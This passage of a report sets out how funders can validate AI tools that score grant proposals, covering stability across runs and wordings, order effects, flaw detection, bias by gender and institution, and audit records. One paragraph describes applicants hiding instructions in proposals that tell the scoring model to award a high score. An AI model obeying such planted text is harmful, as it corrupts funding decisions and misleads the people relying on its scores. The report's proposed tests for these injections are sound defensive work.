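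In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent marked 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart. No student's grade changed, but both sets of marks were more generous than the human marker's.

Using several wordings of the prompt should help more than repeating one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each, and the majority verdicts differed in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating one prompt would not have revealed this problem. When Subasic and colleagues averaged scores over five wordings, correlations with human scores rose from between 0.42 and 0.49 to about 0.54. They didn't compare this with five runs of a single prompt, so some of the gain may come from having more scores. For Gemma on the UK proposals, doubling the number of prompts from five to ten raised the correlation with reviewers only from 0.24 to 0.26.

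Different models tend to agree with one another, as they did on the Swedish fellowships, so combining them gives less protection than their number suggests. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49 on 60 papers, while human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.14. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading models from seven families provide about as much independent information as two judges.

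A funder could send the proposals whose scores vary most between runs or prompts to human reviewers, instead of relying on an average that hides the variation.

### Rewording the proposal

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what a funder needs. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each in a confident and a cautious style, keeping the claims and evidence the same. Six models reviewed both versions. The last two columns show how often only one of the two versions scored above the acceptance threshold of 4.5 out of 10.

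| Model | Average score, confident / cautious | Only the confident version passed | Only the cautious version passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Few of Gemma's decisions changed between the confident and cautious versions, but only because it passed almost every paper. It scored the confident version higher for 52% of papers and the cautious one higher for 9%. With a threshold in the middle of Gemma's score range, many more decisions would have changed.

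Some of the changes in the table are random. Gemini's go in both directions, as we would expect from a model whose scores vary so much between runs. The team also made a second pair of versions that differed in vocabulary and sentence structure. These differences did not change Sonnet's average score, but 16% of papers passed in only one version, split almost evenly between the two. In the confidence test, by contrast, Sonnet's changes overwhelmingly favoured the confident version.

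The cautious versions were rather extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals. Only two of the six models scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. Most of the effect therefore seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging, and ordinary differences in style would probably matter less. An applicant could still deliberately reword a proposal to win a higher score.

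### A measure based on the cut-off

Funders could adopt the share of proposals that cross the cut-off when only the wording changes as a standard measure. It is easier to interpret than a correlation, because each crossing is a decision that would have been different. To calculate it, the funder would:

1. Score a set of past proposals and place the cut-off so that the tool passes the share the funder intends to pass.
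2. Score the same proposals again, unchanged, and count how many end up on the other side.
3. Reword each proposal, have someone check that the content is the same, score it and count the crossings again.
4. Report both counts, with the number of crossings in each direction.

Suppose a tool rejects the lowest 100 of 500 proposals. A plain rerun changes 30 decisions (6%) and rewording changes 55 (11%), so rewording adds about five percentage points to the tool's ordinary variation. The funder should also report the figure for rejected applicants alone. If 15 of the 30 changes on the rerun were rejections that became passes, 15% of rejected applicants would have passed on the second run, which is much more troubling than the overall 6%.

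The same procedure works for a reworded prompt or a new model. It needs a fairly large sample, because if 20 of 200 proposals cross the line, the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 15%. A higher rate is acceptable when people read every flagged proposal than when rejection is automatic, because wrongly placing a proposal below the line then does less harm.

### Swapping the order

When a tool compares proposals in pairs, the funder should run each pair in both orders to check that the tool picks the same proposal each time. A tool that chose at random would fail this check for about half of the pairs.

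Some models reverse their verdict when two texts swap places at least as often as a coin toss would, which is half the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed from 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120B) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports contradictions in 55.6% of pairs for GPT-5.2 on one set of texts and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on another. The 78.7% rate means that position affected GPT-4o-mini's verdicts more than content did.

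The effect of answer order varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from the fair 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the neutron-beam study. Frontier models generally had smaller gaps than cheap ones.

Most contradictions occur when the two texts are close in quality, according to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026). A ranking can therefore be good overall but still depend on the order in which proposals are presented around the funding line, where neighbouring proposals are most alike. A simple correction is to compare each pair in both orders and count contradictory results as a tie, which doubles the number of comparisons. Longer lists have the same problem. When GPT-4o-mini scored papers in groups of five, Huang and Zhou found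 that papers listed earlier got higher scores, even when the order was random.

### Whether the tool notices real flaws

Stability alone doesn't show that a tool's scores are good, since a tool that gives every proposal a 5 passes all five tests perfectly. The ICC can expose such a tool because its formula becomes 0 / 0, which is undefined, when scores don't vary. It also helps detect tools that give nearly every proposal the same score. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an AI judge rated the risk of medical advice twice and gave the same rating 88% of the time, yet the ICC was only 0.16. But a high ICC doesn't establish quality either, since a tool that simply counted words would achieve one.

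A validation study therefore also has to show sensitivity, meaning that the score falls when the proposal gets worse. Thorne and colleagues planted flaws in proposals and tested whether GPT-OSS-20B detected them. They devised 42 kinds of flaw in six categories, partly from the comments of four experienced EPSRC reviewers. Some versions inflated the budget or removed a key team member's skills. Others replaced exact numbers with vague words, such as changing a survey of 1,250 people to one of "many participants".

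The experiment produced more than 7,000 reviews of altered versions. Three other language models compared each review with the planted flaw and decided by majority whether the review had identified it. They did not count criticism general enough to fit any proposal. A person also checked a sample of 50, and two of the three models agreed with the person every time.

The reviews identified only about 21% of the flaws. Mismatches with the funding call did best, at 41%, and clarity flaws worst, at 6%. Here are the rates for each set-up, counting a partial identification as half:

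| Planted flaw | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Expected impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Reviewing section by section was the best set-up in every category and the most repeatable. Its scores were also about 1.2 points lower than those from the other two set-ups. The 41% for mismatches is less impressive than it looks, because the team created the mismatches by changing the call, not the proposal. They suspect that the model had learned from its training what EPSRC calls normally look like, and so detected the odd text.

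The clarity result is more worrying for a funder, because this category included missing methods and numbers as well as awkward writing. No set-up ever detected that the team had removed the explanations of acronyms. Thorne and colleagues think the model fills such gaps from context instead of treating them as faults.

The model's comments on two of the proposals were also compared with the original expert reviews. Most of the model's points were valid, but they concentrated on compliance, such as data protection rules, whereas the experts had usually found the ethics adequate. In the model's single-pass reviews, 42% of the points were negative, compared with 17% in the expert reviews. The experienced reviewers who rated the points agreed less with the model's criticisms than with its praise.

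The study used six proposals from one department, which is too few to establish how well AI detects flaws in grant proposals generally, even with thousands of reviews. All the reviews came from one small model, and some of the planted flaws were artificial. The study is most useful for its method, which lets a funder make many test cases even if it has only a few proposals it may use for testing.

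Stronger models detect more flaws, but detecting a flaw doesn't necessarily change the score. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reviewed 60 research papers with and without planted errors. When five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, while about one in ten reviews of the correct paper did so by coincidence. Yet the contradictions lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100, which for Haiku and Sonnet was smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

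Five wrong numbers may not deserve a large penalty if the tables are right. But Nguyen and Bagci also removed the experiments section and every table. Opus's score then fell by about 6 points and Sonnet's by about 2.5, while Haiku's didn't fall. A funder should therefore record whether the comments mention a planted flaw and how far the score falls, and compare that fall with the variation between reruns of the unchanged proposal. Experts should decide beforehand which flaws should lead to rejection and which are trivial.

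### Replacing the model

A new model version can score more accurately and still disrupt a competition. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the later GPT-5.1 on the same material. Agreement beyond chance was 0.82 on tasks with fairly objective answers, 0.68 on conversations and 0.25 on summary quality. Judging a proposal is probably more like judging a summary than checking a fact.

Changing models can also make the pass mark meaningless. In the experiment on confident writing, average scores for the same papers ranged from 3.6 with GPT-5.5 to 8.0 with Qwen3 VL. A funder that switched from GPT-5.5 to Qwen3 VL and kept a pass mark of 4.5 would go from rejecting most papers to passing almost all of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size did not predict stability within a model family, so a funder cannot assume that a larger model from the same family will be steadier.

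The funder should fix the exact model version, prompt and settings before a round opens and keep them unchanged until the last decision. This is easiest with an open-weight model on the funder's own computers. With a hosted service, the funder needs a guarantee that the provider won't change or withdraw the version partway through, and the records should show which version produced each score.

Any later change calls for a retest, even one that looks minor, such as new software for extracting text from PDFs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a substantially rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. The "la Caixa" Foundation retrains its models every year, so it would need to retest them every year.

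To check a model update, the funder can keep a fixed set of past proposals, together with copies containing planted flaws, and run the old and new versions on all of them. It should compare average scores, how many proposals cross the cut-off, detection of each kind of flaw, and agreement with experts. Some disagreement between versions is unavoidable because the old version's own scores vary between runs. If two ten-run averages from the old version correlate with each other at only 0.62, a new version whose ten-run average correlates with them at 0.60 has changed very little. If that correlation is 0.30, the new version is a different tool, and the funder's earlier evidence on false rejections no longer applies. Staff should keep some of the test proposals back for a final check, in case they have tuned the prompt to the others.

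## Unfair treatment of applicants and of unusual ideas

A stable tool that agrees well with past reviewers can still be unfair, because those reviewers may have been unfair. Sandström and Thelwall tested LLMs on a famous example of this problem, the Swedish fellowship applications from 1994.

### The Swedish fellowships

For *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) obtained fellowship reviewers' scores after a court ruled that the scores were public documents. Sixteen of the 62 men who applied and four of the 52 women won fellowships. Reviewers gave the men an average of 2.46 out of 4 for scientific competence and the women 2.21.

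To check whether the men had simply published more, Wennerås and Wold gave each applicant "impact points", counting every paper by the impact factor of its journal (roughly, how often other researchers cite an average paper there in a year). They then fitted a formula that predicts the competence score. Leaving out a smaller bonus for a letter of recommendation, it was

score = 2.09 + 0.0033 × impact points + 0.21 if male + 0.22 if a committee member had ties to the applicant.

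A woman therefore needed 0.21 / 0.0033, or about 64, extra impact points to get the same score as a man, the equivalent of three more papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 points, hence the much-quoted claim that women had to be 2.5 times as productive as men. Ties to a committee member were worth 67 points, even though the rules barred that member from scoring the applicant.

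The ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying gap in scores, which was a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Publications had little effect on the score, so it took many papers to make up that difference.

The size of the gender gap is now disputed. In *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, Sandström describes reanalysing the archived records with a colleague. They could reproduce the original sums, but the gender effect largely disappeared once they modelled the differences between committees and fields. Wennerås and Wold had included field and committee, but they counted an impact point as equally valuable everywhere. Researchers in behavioural and social medicine often published in national journals and report series, which would have earned them few points. But 114 applicants spread over 11 committees leaves about ten per committee, so a more detailed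 model could easily miss a real gap of 0.2. Sandström says the result doesn't show that evaluation is free of gender bias.

Larger studies find smaller differences. Schmaling and Gallo (2023), in *Gender differences in peer reviewed grant applications, awards, and amounts*, combined data on nearly 1.3 million applications and found that women's success rate was one percentage point lower than men's, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people reapplying, the gap was nine points, but that figure came from only seven samples. At Canada's health research funder, women's success rate over 15 years was 3.2 points lower than men's, according to *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates*. The gap varied between the funder's institutes, and women did better than men at the one for Aboriginal peoples' health.

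If an AI tool copies this kind of bias from reviewers, the funder can't detect it by correlating the tool's scores with the reviewers' scores, because the correlation would rise as the tool learned the bias.

### Which gaps to measure

A validation study should compare applicants by gender, first language, institution, career stage and field. It can make each comparison in several ways:

| Comparison | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
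|---|---|---|
| Average AI score and pass rate | Whether one group does better overall | The groups' proposals may differ in quality |
| AI scores at equal expert scores | Whether the tool adds to any gap in the experts' scores | The experts may be biased |
| AI scores at equal later merit | Whether the tool undervalues one group's research | Only funded projects have results, and funding itself brings success |

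These comparisons can contradict one another. Suppose experts mark women 0.2 points too low. A tool that copies the experts shows no gender gap at equal expert scores, but it marks women 0.2 points lower than men at equal merit. A tool that measures merit perfectly has no gap at equal merit, but appears to favour women by 0.2 points at equal expert scores. A funder that checked only against its experts would choose the first tool, even though the second is fair.

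Noise in reviewers' scores can make a tool look biased even when neither the tool nor the reviewers are. Suppose proposals from large universities are half a point better on average, and each proposal is scored by three reviewers, whose average has a reliability of about 0.49. About half of the difference between a proposal's score and the average for its group is then luck. If a proposal from a large university and one from a small university both score 4, the first is probably better by (1 − 0.49) × 0.5, or about 0.26 points. A tool that measured quality perfectly would score the first proposal higher by that amount, and would therefore look biased against small universities when compared with the reviewers.

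Treating good proposals equally can also produce unequal pass rates. For example, full review might advance 40% of proposals from senior researchers and 20% from junior ones. If a tool passes 90% of the proposals that full review would advance and 30% of the others in both groups, it will pass 54% of the senior proposals and 42% of the junior ones. To equalise those rates, the funder would have to apply a different standard to each group.

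For triage, recall by group matters most, because a false rejection denies the applicant a chance of funding. Comparing recall between groups also takes a lot of data. With 100 good proposals in each group, the difference between 90% recall in one and 80% in the other is only just distinguishable from chance. If one proposal in 20 is good enough to fund, getting 100 good ones takes about 2,000 proposals per group.

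Earlier funding decisions affect applicants' later merit, which makes it a less objective comparison than it looks. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) cites a Dutch study of early-career applicants who had nearly identical review scores but fell on either side of the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because the unsuccessful applicants were less likely to apply again. If reviewers once favoured men, men's later records will look better, and a tool that scores men higher will appear to have predicted this correctly.

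### Changing only the name or institution

A paired test can check for unfair treatment without measuring merit. The funder makes two copies of each proposal, identical except for the applicant's name or university, and has the tool score both. Any consistent difference in scores must come from the detail that changed.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, varied the author details on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and found that LLMs consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Gender effects were smaller and differed between models. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, report that this test covered 252 papers and nine models. Gemini and Llama tended to rate papers higher under male names, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral tended to favour female ones. In a similar experiment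 with 330 economics papers, LLMs gave higher ratings to papers attributed to top male economists than to papers attributed to top female economists or to no one. The economists' fame may explain some of that gap.

*Justice in Judgment* also found stronger biases in the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible score. For example, a model might give both copies a 6 but put the chance of a 7 at 30% for the copy from the famous university and 10% for the other. A single whole-number score hides that difference, but averaging many runs to make scores more stable would let the difference affect the ranking.

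Telling the model to be fair doesn't reliably remove bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites research in which such instructions often reduced bias only superficially. It also mentions a hiring test in which leading models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, so a funder can't assume it knows in advance which way a model will be biased.

A funder running its own test should use many names for each group, because a single name may also suggest an age or social class. It should count how many proposals cross the cut-off in each direction. Suppose that of 500 proposals, 30 pass only with the famous university and 10 pass only with the obscure one. If there were no bias, these 40 proposals should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 450 tests.

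The result is easier to interpret for names than for institutions, because an applicant's gender has no bearing on a project's quality, while a university may own equipment the project needs, such as a microscope. The funder should therefore describe the equipment identically in both copies, so that only the university's reputation differs.

### Gaps that remain when names are hidden

A tool that never sees names or institutions passes the paired test automatically, but its scores can still differ between groups. Kousha and Thelwall studied the scores ChatGPT gave to 89,744 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment after seeing only their titles and abstracts. In each of 34 fields, they ranked the articles by ChatGPT's score and by expert score, then compared how articles with male and female first authors moved between the two rankings. Switching from expert scores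 to ChatGPT's favoured men in 23 fields and women in 11. The difference was statistically significant in 13 fields, and it favoured men in 11 of those.

A preference for certain methods could explain the gender gap in ChatGPT's scores. Earlier work cited by Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT scores theory, statistics and experiments higher than surveys, and in some fields women use qualitative methods more often. Complexity of writing didn't explain the gap. But the expert scores were only departmental averages, because the assessors had destroyed the scores for individual articles. When Kousha and Thelwall compared men's and women's citations, their result went in the opposite direction to that of an earlier study that had used the individual scores. The gap may therefore be partly an artefact of the averages.

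Differences between fields are better established. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published between 2003 and 2023. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest average scores, and veterinary science had the lowest. Newer articles scored higher in every field, although the model wasn't given the publication date. Articles with Canadian first authors scored above average in all 26 fields and those with Indian first authors generally did not, but English-speaking countries had no clear advantage. Within fields, publication year, country and abstract length together explained only about 12% of the variation in scores.

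Without expert scores for the same articles, these figures can't separate bias from real differences in quality. They do show that a funder shouldn't apply the same pass mark to chemists and historians. Ranking proposals within each field avoids this, but it assumes that the fields are equally strong. Human scores may also need to be ranked within fields. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2026), in *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, analysed 39,280 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation and found that reviews in the social sciences and humanities were more critical.

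### Whether tools prefer familiar ideas

A tool that learned from past decisions might undervalue proposals unlike those the funder has supported before, but there is little direct evidence of this. In the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 trial, the models would have rejected one eventual winner and the human checkers another. Both projects were unusual for the programme. People may therefore have the same weakness, and two cases are too few to show whether theirs is worse than the models'.

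A much larger study, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026), examined how applicants use AI, so it is not evidence on this point. It covers about 5,700 confidential proposals from two US universities, including unsuccessful ones, and 131,000 public awards from NIH and NSF.

The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. This let them estimate how much of each later abstract an LLM had modified. They then measured how much each abstract differed from everything the same agency had funded the year before, using software that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics.

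AI use rose sharply from 2023, and abstracts with more of it were more similar to recent awards. Awards at the 75th percentile of AI involvement ranked lower for distinctiveness than those at the 25th, by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's work only with that researcher's other work, so the result doesn't merely reflect which scientists use AI. It probably doesn't reflect style alone either, because having an LLM rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness. But researchers may use AI more often for their safer projects, and the team describes its findings as correlations.

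The same increase in AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at NIH, but with no detectable difference at NSF. Qian said in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that, to the team's knowledge, both agencies rely on human reviewers. If so, any preference at NIH came from those reviewers, and the study doesn't measure how an AI reviewer would treat unusual ideas. Its findings suggest, however, that a tool trained on recent awards would have fewer unusual examples to learn from.

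Funders could use the distance measure to test their own tools. They would calculate how far each past proposal was from earlier awards, then check whether the tool passes the most distinctive fifth as often as other proposals with similar expert scores. Since the experts may also dislike unfamiliar work, a separate panel should judge a sample of the distinctive proposals for originality alone.

Some original projects would score badly whoever judged them. Trattner and LaRosa describe two researchers who want to study AI-driven news systems, one in a language with few speakers and the other in English. The English project already has data and preliminary results, so a panel could reasonably call it more feasible. But if funders always choose the readier project, news systems in the smaller language will remain unstudied because nobody has studied them before. A tool that scored feasibility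 accurately would also favour the English project. The funder therefore needs another remedy, and Trattner and LaRosa propose small grants for preparatory work.

### Preference for AI-written text

In the experiment with one-page research plans, run largely at the University of Tokyo's Kavli IPMU research institute, Liu and colleagues found that both AI models scored AI-written plans about 0.9 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale. The models rated the AI plan higher for all eight projects, while the human reviewers preferred the human plan for five.

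The models' preference was largest in the scores for clarity and for planning of tools and data, at about 1.2 points, and was between 0.6 and 0.75 points for methods and feasibility. They didn't favour their own developers' products, since Claude gave plans written by Claude a lower average score than plans from the other two AI systems. Both models correctly identified who had written every plan, but their preference was just as large when they scored the plans before having to judge their origin.

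The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight human plans, and they varied widely in quality. The human reviewers also often disagreed, so the models' preference may reflect real strengths that the reviewers missed. Liu and colleagues say the preference is consistent with four earlier papers, but all four date from 2024 and tested older models.

NIH said in 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). If NIH also scored applications with a tool that preferred AI-written text, it would favor applicants who broke that rule.

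To measure the effect, a funder can have people and LLMs write up the same ideas, and ask experts to score the results without knowing which is which. The tool's excess preference is then

(tool's score for AI text − tool's score for human text) − (experts' score for AI text − experts' score for human text).

For Claude in the Kavli IPMU experiment, this is (4.47 − 3.59) − (3.51 − 3.52), or 0.89. Subtracting the experts' difference matters because some AI-written proposals really are better. The test should include text from several LLMs, and human drafts that an LLM only polished, since many applicants will submit something in between.

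### Applicants who write for the machine

Applicants who know that a tool will score their proposals will tailor them to it. Thelwall and Kurt warn that authors may design their abstracts to raise their scores. Articles with longer abstracts scored higher in all 26 fields they studied, though probably in part because better journals allow longer abstracts. An applicant could also run a draft through a similar model repeatedly, keeping any changes that raise the score, whether or not they improve the proposal.

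To test whether applicants can game the tool, a team can revise rejected proposals to score as high as possible without changing the projects. Experts then judge both versions blind. If 40 of 100 rejected proposals now pass and the experts think no better of them, the tool is easy to game. This test is harsher than harmless rephrasing because the team is searching for the tool's weaknesses. The funder should repeat it in later rounds as applicants learn what raises their scores.

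An applicant can cheat by adding hidden instructions to give the proposal a high score. A human reader wouldn't notice them, but the software passes them to the model. A study should add such instructions to copies of past proposals and check that the scores don't change and that staff receive an alert. It should also test instructions in plain view, in attachments and in references. One simple safeguard is to compare the text that the software extracts with what a person can see on the page.

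### AI scores as a check on human bias

AI scores could also help to expose unfairness by people. Sandström and Thelwall suggest using them to look for bias, or for applicants who were unlucky enough to get several harsh reviewers. This might catch favouritism like the Swedish bonus for ties to the committee. A tool that reads only an anonymous proposal has no information about the applicant's connections, so if well-connected applicants regularly did better with reviewers than with the tool, the funder would have a reason to investigate.

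A disagreement between the tool and reviewers would only be a reason to investigate, because the tool may have its own biases and current evidence on its accuracy is modest. Gemma 3 27B's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with those of UK reviewers, which means they account for about 7% of the variation in the reviewers' scores. Two proposals, or two groups of applicants, can therefore have equal AI scores but differ greatly in merit. A sensible response would be to send the proposals with the largest disagreements to new reviewers who see neither the AI score nor the earlier reviews.

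The stronger argument for AI tools is that their biases are easier to measure. A funder can test a tool with thousands of name swaps before a competition opens, and reject or adjust it if it fails. Testing people the same way requires a different reviewer for each version of a proposal, because someone who has read one version can't read another as if it were new. Reviewers' scores can also be hard to obtain, and Wennerås and Wold had to go to court to see the ones they studied.

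## Documenting training data and keeping an audit trail

Wennerås and Wold could examine the Swedish reviewers' scores because the council had kept them, and Sandström could recheck the analysis decades later because an archive still held the records. An AI tool may leave no such records unless the funder decides in advance what to store. The funder needs documents that describe the tool and the data used to build it, and an audit trail, which is a stored record that lets a third party reconstruct how the funder reached a particular decision.

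### What a funder can and can't document

A funder can fully document the past decisions it used to train or tune the tool, the prompts, the thresholds and the test data, because it chose or made these itself. It usually can't document the text on which a commercial model was first trained, because developers rarely publish more than an outline. The same is often true of open-weight models. Anyone can download Gemma 3 27B, for example, but Google hasn't released its training text.

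A model may have picked up biases as well as facts from its training text. Thelwall and colleagues warn that a developer's political priorities, or its choice of training data, could influence decisions about research on sensitive subjects such as gender identity. A funder can test for such biases, but it can't rule them out by inspecting the training text.

The usual formats for these documents come from machine-learning research. Electronic components come with a sheet describing how they behave, and *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed the same for data. The sheet covers why someone assembled the data, how people collected and labelled it, what is missing from it, and which uses it suits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short companion document for the trained model, covering its intended uses and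 its performance for different groups of people.

A funder learns most from the datasheet's question about labels. If the "la Caixa" Foundation retrains its models on screened-out proposals as planned, the "weak" examples will include proposals that peer reviewers scored low and proposals that no peer reviewer read. The datasheet should give the number of each and state whether average scores include those from reviewers whom the applicants nominated.

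The funder should record every prompt it tries, including those it drops. Suppose staff try 30 prompts on the same 200 proposals, and every prompt has a true correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 30 would appear to reach about 0.4 by chance. Real prompts share a model and a set of proposals, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but staff can measure it only on proposals they didn't use to choose the prompt.

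Omissions from the prompt matter too. Some UKRI calls carry a "highlight notice" naming topics that the council particularly welcomes. Thelwall and colleagues left these notices out because they didn't know whether the reviewers had seen them or how much weight the reviewers had given them. That was sensible for an experiment, but in a live competition, leaving them out would penalise applicants who had followed the notice, and nobody could discover this without the full prompt.

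*Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025) offers funders more specific help. The Research on Research Institute published this handbook after two years of work with 13 funders, and it includes guidance on data, technical implementation and evaluation. It doesn't advocate automated funding decisions. It defines an AI system as the software plus "the broader system of people, data and processes" around it. On that definition, the documents have to cover who selected the past decisions, who approved the cutoff and how staff use the scores, none of which a developer's model card can contain.

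The best public source on a model's original training text is likely to be the summary that EU law now requires from developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers the types of data, their approximate size, the main public datasets and the latest date of collection. Developers also list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected text from, ranked by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer. A funder could learn from this that a model was trained on text from a particular publisher's website, but not whether that text included a particular paper. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Gemma 3.

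### Leakage from old proposals

The date when the training data was collected is useful because a model tested on old proposals may have been trained on text about what became of them. The models that Sandström and Thelwall tested on the 1994 Swedish applications had probably been trained on many medical papers published since then. Even without personal information, a model might identify a distinctive project from its topic and methods.

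Funders' websites are another source of leakage. UKRI's public database, Gateway to Research, summarises the projects it funds but leaves out the proposals it rejected, so a model trained on those summaries could use familiarity with a project as a clue that it was funded. Leakage is a more serious concern when a tool performs surprisingly well. Google gives August 2024 as the end of Gemma 3's training data, which could therefore include some awards from the 2023 competitions, but with a correlation of only 0.26, Gemma probably gained little from any such clue. The neutron-beam study shows no sign of leakage either. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been trained on papers from the experiments it ranked, but its ranking predicted publications no better than chance.

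Tuning a model on past decisions also makes testing harder, because applicants often revise a rejected proposal and submit it again. If the funder shuffles ten years of proposals and holds back a random fifth for testing, it may train the tool on the 2022 version of a project and test it on the 2023 version. The tool can then do well on the test by recalling the earlier version. To prevent this, the funder can train on rounds before a chosen date, test on later rounds, and remove from the test any project that also appears in the training set.

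For a ready-made LLM, the cleanest test uses unpublished proposals submitted after the model's training data ended. The funder can also compare the tool's results on proposals from before and after that date. Suppose its correlation with reviewers is 0.40 on the older proposals and 0.25 on the newer ones. Leakage could explain the drop, but with 150 proposals in each group, chance could too. The funder would need about 275 in each group to distinguish a difference of that size from chance, and even then the drop may occur because the newer proposals are harder to judge.

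Staff can test for memorised text by giving the model the first half of a funded project's public summary and asking it to continue. If it reproduces the rest almost word for word, the summary was very likely in its training data. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models recite more when they are larger, when the text appeared many times in training and when the opening is longer. A model that can't recite a text may still have learned from it. For example, it might have learned that a drug trial failed without memorising the sentence that reported it.

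Other tests measure how well the model predicts a text, on the theory that it predicts text from its training data better. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such tests barely beat guessing in most of the settings they tried. A more practical check is to ask the model which papers or results followed from each proposal and count the correct answers.

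None of these checks helps if the tool can search the web while it scores, as Stanford Impact Labs' system did. In a test on past proposals, the funder has to switch the search off or limit it to pages that existed at the application deadline.

### Keeping proposals confidential

New proposals are the best test material and also the most sensitive, because they contain unpublished ideas. UKRI provided and controlled an offline, cloud-based system for the study of Gemma, and only UKRI's technical staff could install software on it. Thelwall and colleagues had to request each program, and some were impossible or impractical to install, which limited the analyses they could run.

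This arrangement helps auditors because the model stays fixed and the tool can't look up applicants. But outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on the same proposals. UKRI could let independent auditors work inside the system, as it did with the research team.

Using a stronger commercial model usually means sending the proposals to another company's computers. The contract can forbid the company from training on them. The funder should also find out how long the company keeps the text, whether its staff may read it when checking for misuse, and which subcontractors handle it.

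A model tuned on confidential proposals can retain details of them, which matters for the "la Caixa" Foundation's plan to open its screening algorithm to the public. An outsider with a copy of a proposal might be able to infer from a model's unusually confident answer that the foundation had received it, even though the foundation's models only classify texts and can't reproduce an old application. The foundation could test for this before opening the system to applicants.

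### The record of one rejection

Suppose a tool scores a proposal ten times, averages the results and rejects anything below 4.25. Nine runs give seven 4s and two 5s. On the tenth, the model answers "between 4 and 5", and the software records only the first number, 4. The average is 4.2, so the proposal fails. If the software had recorded 4.5, the average would have been 4.25 and the proposal would have passed. A score of 4.2 looks normal, so an auditor could find the problem only in the model's ten original answers.

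A record for this proposal would need at least these fields:

| Field | What to store | Question it lets an auditor answer |
|---|---|---|
| File version | The submitted file and the text that the software extracted from it | Did the model receive the right proposal, and all of it? |
| Model version | The exact version of the model and of the software that ran it | Was this the tool that the funder had validated? |
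| Prompt | The full instructions, criteria and any added material | Did the model apply the criteria published for this call? |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits, and whether web search was on | Could the model have missed text or looked up the applicant? |
| Every raw output | All scores and comments, including failed runs | Did anyone drop, repeat or misread a result? |
| Aggregation rule | How the software turned the outputs into one score | Does a recalculation give the same score? |
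| Threshold | The cutoff, who set it and when | Did every applicant face the same cutoff, fixed in advance? |
| What the human saw | The screen and documents shown to each checker | Could the checker have noticed the mistake? |
| Decision | Each checker's own verdict and the final outcome | Who rejected the proposal, and did anyone disagree? |
| Reasons | The checkers' explanation in their own words | Do the reasons fit this proposal and the criteria? |
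| Time | When each step happened | Did the checker have time to read the proposal before deciding? |

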